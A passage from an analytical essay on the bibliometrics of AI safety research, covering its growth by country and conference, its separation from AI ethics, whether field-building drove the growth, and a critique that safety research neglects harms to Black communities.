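The group's newer figures run to 2024. ETO's *AI safety* reports that authors in the United States contributed to 11,829 safety articles, or 21 per cent of the world total, which implies about 56,000 worldwide. ETO's figures for all AI research imply about 1.85 million articles, so safety makes up around 3 per cent. That is less than the 6.4 per cent at the leading conferences, where the field has changed most, even though ETO's definition is much broader. The likely reason is that most AI articles apply existing methods to medicine, engineering and other subjects, in journals that have little to do with the debate about safety.

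### Safety and ethics as separate fields

Roytburg and Miller also found that, among authors with at least two papers, 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics. Their separate figures for the two fields imply that of every 100 collaborations, about 47 were between two safety researchers, 36 were between two ethics researchers and 17 were between the fields. If people had chosen co-authors without regard to field, about half of collaborations would have crossed fields.

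The two fields are separate, but the evidence that contact between them depends on a few people is weaker than it looks. In Roytburg and Miller's network, the best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58 per cent of the shortest paths between the fields, but the figure was still 52.9 per cent when the labels were shuffled at random. Most co-authorship networks have a few very busy members, and this one would depend on them whatever they studied. The distance between the fields is more convincing evidence of separation. Only 16.9 per cent of pairs with one author from each field were connected by five steps or fewer, compared with the 21.5 per cent expected by chance. Half of the authors in the network had used keywords from both lists, however, so many people write about both subjects even if they seldom work with people in the other field.

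Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 1,770 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*. They found that researchers in both fields worry about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. But ethics researchers mostly study injustice and harms that have already happened, while safety researchers try to anticipate what more capable systems might do. Part of this contrast may come from the sample. The ethics papers came from two conferences, but no peer-reviewed conference was devoted to safety alone, so the safety papers came largely from a list of laboratories and individual researchers. Such a list will favour people who already call themselves safety researchers.

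Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think the two fields should begin with problems they share, without first settling their disagreements about values. They warn that when one group handles only fairness and the other only alignment, the groups tend to rediscover each other's ideas and neglect problems that fall between them. Roytburg and Miller suggest a benchmark that requires a model both to resist jailbreaks and to treat social groups fairly. An ordinary research group could work on this benchmark, and it would reveal any conflict between the two goals.

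### Did field-building cause the growth?

The share of safety papers had its largest proportional rise between 2023 and 2024. Submissions to the 2024 conferences began in about summer 2023, so 2024 was the first year in which every accepted paper could have been a response to ChatGPT. The timing fits at least three explanations. Field-builders may have trained and funded the new authors, companies may have needed chatbots that followed instructions and did not embarrass them, or researchers may have become alarmed, as Hinton and Bengio did.

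If field-building were the main direct cause of the growth in safety papers, most of the new papers should have some connection to field-building organisations. The LessWrong post searched papers for the names of safety organisations, fellowships and funders. It found a connection in 5 of the 9 safety papers from 2019, but only 150 of the 954 it could retrieve from 2026. Those 150 made up about 1.3 per cent of all papers the conferences accepted that year, while safety papers as a whole made up 8.3 per cent. The search missed perhaps a tenth of the affiliations, far too few to explain the difference. BlueDot Impact, a field-building organisation, funded the analysis with a grant, though the results limit how much credit field-builders can claim.

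Safety research has grown most in subjects that are useful to companies, as we would expect if commercial demand were driving it. Papers about attacking, defending or constraining models rose from about 6 in 2020 to 770 in 2025, or from 18 to 60 per cent of safety papers, and account for roughly three-fifths of the total growth. Interpretability and monitoring account for just under another third. The influence of field-building is easier to see there, because Olah, Nanda and their colleagues supplied the tools and tutorials. But commercial demand and field-building can both explain some of the same work. Hendrycks had urged researchers to study robustness before ChatGPT existed, and a company and a philanthropist worried about AI may both want to fund the same paper on jailbreaks.

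Alarm about extinction is the hardest of the three to find in the data. Only 28 papers in six years were about control, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk, the subjects that alarm should have led people to study. Safety's share at the three largest conferences also kept growing by about two percentage points a year, whereas a scare should fade. A classification by subject cannot rule out alarm as a cause, because it could have worked indirectly if it led governments to spend money or students to choose a thesis on interpretability.

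Geography offers another test, because the organisations that train and fund safety researchers are concentrated in the United States and Britain. These are ETO's figures for growth between 2019 and 2024:

| Country | Growth in safety articles | Growth in all AI articles |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 66% | 35% |
| United Kingdom | 119% | 48% |
| China | 365% | 119% |
| India | 1,481% | 212% |

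Safety's share of AI research rose by about a quarter in the United States, doubled in China and grew fivefold in India. The American share started higher, and the definition of safety research is so broad that many of the Indian and Chinese articles may be about explaining medical predictions or detecting bias. Still, this pattern is hard to attribute to fellowships in Berkeley and London.

The spread of language models may be a simpler explanation than any of the three. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports that research on large language models grew almost tenfold (886 per cent) between 2019 and 2024. The number of safety papers at the three conferences grew faster, about fortyfold over the same years, but the two figures may not be comparable. Language models probably spread faster at the leading conferences than in research generally, and the safety count started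 from nine papers.

Similar questions arose before ChatGPT. Juric and colleagues found a marked increase in safety research from 2015, the year of the Puerto Rico letter. They attributed most of the growth to near-term applications in areas such as transport and medicine. They noted that topics tied to long-term concerns, such as whether people can interrupt an AI system, received less attention. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that early estimates of spending on safety had left out academics who studied verification or transparency for their own reasons. Conference counts now include such academics, whether or not field-builders reached them.

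This evidence suggests that field-building directly produced a minority of the new papers, perhaps one in six, and that language models and the companies selling them created most of the demand. Field-building's indirect influence could be much larger, because an author with no connection to the safety community might still use its benchmarks, its free software or a problem from one of its lists. Citations could help measure that influence. If unconnected authors rely heavily on work that safety organisations funded before 2023, field-builders prepared problems that others took up once language models made them publishable. If those authors mostly cite company reports and one another, the growth would probably have happened without field-building.

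### Whose harms the growth leaves out

Silva and Oduro wanted to know whether research that claims to protect humanity pays attention to the harms AI does to Black people. They draw on Sylvia Wynter, a Jamaican theorist who argues that modern Western thought treats one kind of person, the white middle-class man, as if he represented everyone. Applied to AI, the argument is that the definition of safety determines whose suffering counts as a catastrophe and whose counts as mere bias.

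They stated in advance that their argument would fail if, for example, research on race spread through the mainstream conferences along with safety, which it did not. Only 11 per cent of safety abstracts mention any harm to people or social groups, a share that barely changed as the field grew, compared with 78 per cent of ethics abstracts. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and none names Black communities. Of the 254 papers in the study that focus on race, 55 per cent appeared at the three ethics conferences, which publish 2.5 per cent of all the papers.

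Silva and Oduro concede that the definition partly guaranteed this result, because it assigns most research on social bias to ethics. They therefore also looked at the wording of each abstract, whatever its class. Only three of the 254 described racial harm in the language of safety. Abstracts are still a narrow basis for judging what researchers care about. A paper on the internal computations of a language model is unlikely to name any community, though its authors may hope that their methods will help everyone.

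Few of the accepted papers are about catastrophic dangers, so a preoccupation with extinction does not explain the silence about present harms very well. Max Tegmark, who organised the Puerto Rico conference, has argued for that priority on the grounds that other problems will not matter if everyone is dead. Someone who shares his view could reply that interpretability research is also meant to prevent catastrophe, and a count by subject does not record researchers' motives.

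The criticism is most persuasive where safety methods themselves cause the harm. Several papers in the sample found that filters for toxic language, and in one case alignment training, work worse for racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. A filter that misclassifies someone's dialect as abuse is failing at its own task, and engineers would normally call that a safety defect, but the researchers who documented these failures presented them as ethics problems. There is a similar division in company policies on dangerous AI. Most specify what will trigger a response to weapons, hacking or loss of control, but not to discrimination. Silva and Oduro found two exceptions, from the chip maker Nvidia and the language model company Cohere. Nvidia's policy requires an ethics committee to review cases of "unlawful discrimination at scale".
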